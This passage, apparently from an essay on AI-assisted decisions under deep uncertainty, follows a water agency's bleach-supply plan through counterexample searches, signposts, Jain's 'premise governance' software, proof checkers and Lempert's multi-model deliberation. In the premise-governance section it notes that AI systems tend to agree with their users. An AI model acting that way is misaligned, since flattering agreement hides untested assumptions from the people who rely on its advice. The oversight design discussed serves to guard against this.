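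Outsiders can also search for counterexamples, as Robalino and Lempert did with their own conclusion about carbon taxes. The agency could offer a university team or a competing AI company a reward for finding any future that lies outside the two conditions but in which the simulated plan still fails. As with Robalino and Lempert's search, finding nothing would not provide a bound like the one from 300 random runs. The agency has to pay for the search and give outsiders access to the model, and the search can find only failures that the model can represent.

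Some signposts do not depend on a model. Staff could test the strength of the stored bleach every week and calculate how many days it would last. If the supply fell below 25 days, they would order more, whether the cause was heat, a leak or something nobody had considered. This simple chemical test would catch the fault in the bleach plan, though it would also raise some false alarms. It works because the agency can buy more bleach within days or weeks. A signpost for the reservoir could come too late, because the reservoir might take ten years to build.

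### Listing the premises

In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) proposes "premise governance" for people who use AI systems to make decisions under deep uncertainty. Jain worries that fluent advice can hide its assumptions and that AI systems tend to agree with their users, so people accept assumptions as facts without examining them.

Under the proposal, separate software keeps a list of the premises that justify a decision, and the AI system can only suggest changes to it. Each premise is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a standard the human expert has set. The software blocks an important action until every premise the action depends on is committed, unless the expert overrides the block and the software records the risk.

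The software presents a "decision slice" so that the expert does not have to read the whole list. The slice contains the disputed premise, the evidence against it, what would change if the premise were false, and one or two ways to settle the dispute.

Jain's example is a physics teacher whose student scores 85 percent on practice drills. The AI system lists as a premise that drill scores show real understanding. In class, the student cannot explain the physics, so the premise becomes contested, and the system suggests a short test in which the student teaches the idea back. The student fails, and the teacher changes the lessons before moving on.

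The bleach plan assumes that stored bleach keeps its strength. If this premise were on the list, a chemist could contest it and a laboratory could settle the question in a day. But the software can trace connections only between recorded premises. If neither the AI system nor the staff realized that the plan depended on this one, it would be missing from the list, and the software would approve the plan. Dewar's Assumption-Based Planning has the same weakness.

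Lists of premises also take experts' time, and busy staff may override the blocks out of habit. Jain predicts that premise governance would lead people to accept bad advice less often, reach equally good decisions faster and reopen fewer settled questions. These predictions are testable, but the paper reports no experiment. It also leaves open how to record conflicts that the parties cannot resolve, which are common under deep uncertainty.

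### How proofs differ

Jain contrasts deep uncertainty with easier cases in which a machine can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules. A reader who trusts the checker, and has made sure that it checked the theorem they care about, can rely on the result without following the proof or knowing how the system found it.

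People can verify a mathematical proof because it belongs to a closed system. Oreskes and colleagues explain that its symbols have fixed meanings that do not depend on measurements of the world.

If the simulation were simple enough, an AI system might improve on the engineers' 300 runs by proving that, for all inputs within the stated ranges, the program never reports a failure outside the two conditions. The bound on such failures in the simulation would then fall from 1 percent to zero. The proof would still apply only to the program, which counts liters and doesn't account for real bleach weakening in the heat.

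### Lempert's case for many models and shared deliberation

Two 2025 publications by Lempert defend RDM's approach at a time when experts expect to be surprised. *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* argues that experts should help identify policies that will turn out well whatever happens, and stop trying to tell the public what will happen. In a RAND paper on the "Great Acceleration", the rapid growth of human activity over the past 75 years, Lempert adds that relying on predictions can undermine trust. Lempert recommends using several models, continuing to learn, and having experts work out robust solutions with decision makers and the public.

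RAND calls the process "deliberation with analysis". As Lempert and colleagues describe it, participants agree on their objectives, work with experts to produce and interpret information, and then reconsider their objectives and choices. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) extends the approach to people who disagree about what the problem is. Lempert and Turner solve the Lake Problem separately for three worldviews and then compare the solutions.

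Using several models and widening the discussion are sensible responses to an opaque model, because the board depends less on any one model and more people can notice an omission. A plant operator who has seen bleach weaken in August might speak up at a meeting, even if they know nothing about simulations.

The approach assumes, however, that someone can build the rival models and explain why they disagree. The board has an opaque model partly because it lacks such experts. If it asks other AI systems for models, it may end up with several opaque ones that share the same faults. Finding policies that turn out well whatever happens also requires estimating what each policy would do, which again means trusting a model. Lempert supports the claim that the approach can repair trust with argument rather than measurement.

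A rival model used to check a closed one can be very small. Suppose an engineer knows that the agency's reserve of bleach lasts 25 days at current demand. After seven years of 3 percent growth, demand is 23 percent higher and the reserve lasts about 20 days, which is close to the thresholds in the briefing. But by the same arithmetic, a 30-day delivery delay should empty the tanks even if demand does not grow. This conflicts with the briefing, which states that the plan fails only if demand growth and delay both exceed their thresholds.

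Hodges wrote that a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". Here, the mismatch leads the engineer to ask the AI system why a 30-day delay does no harm when demand is flat. It answers that the plan relies on an emergency supplier who can cover today's demand but not much more. The agency can call that supplier and ask for a contract. The engineer has found an important premise with a few minutes of arithmetic and no understanding of the simulation. The same check would not have revealed the effect of heat, because the arithmetic leaves it out too.
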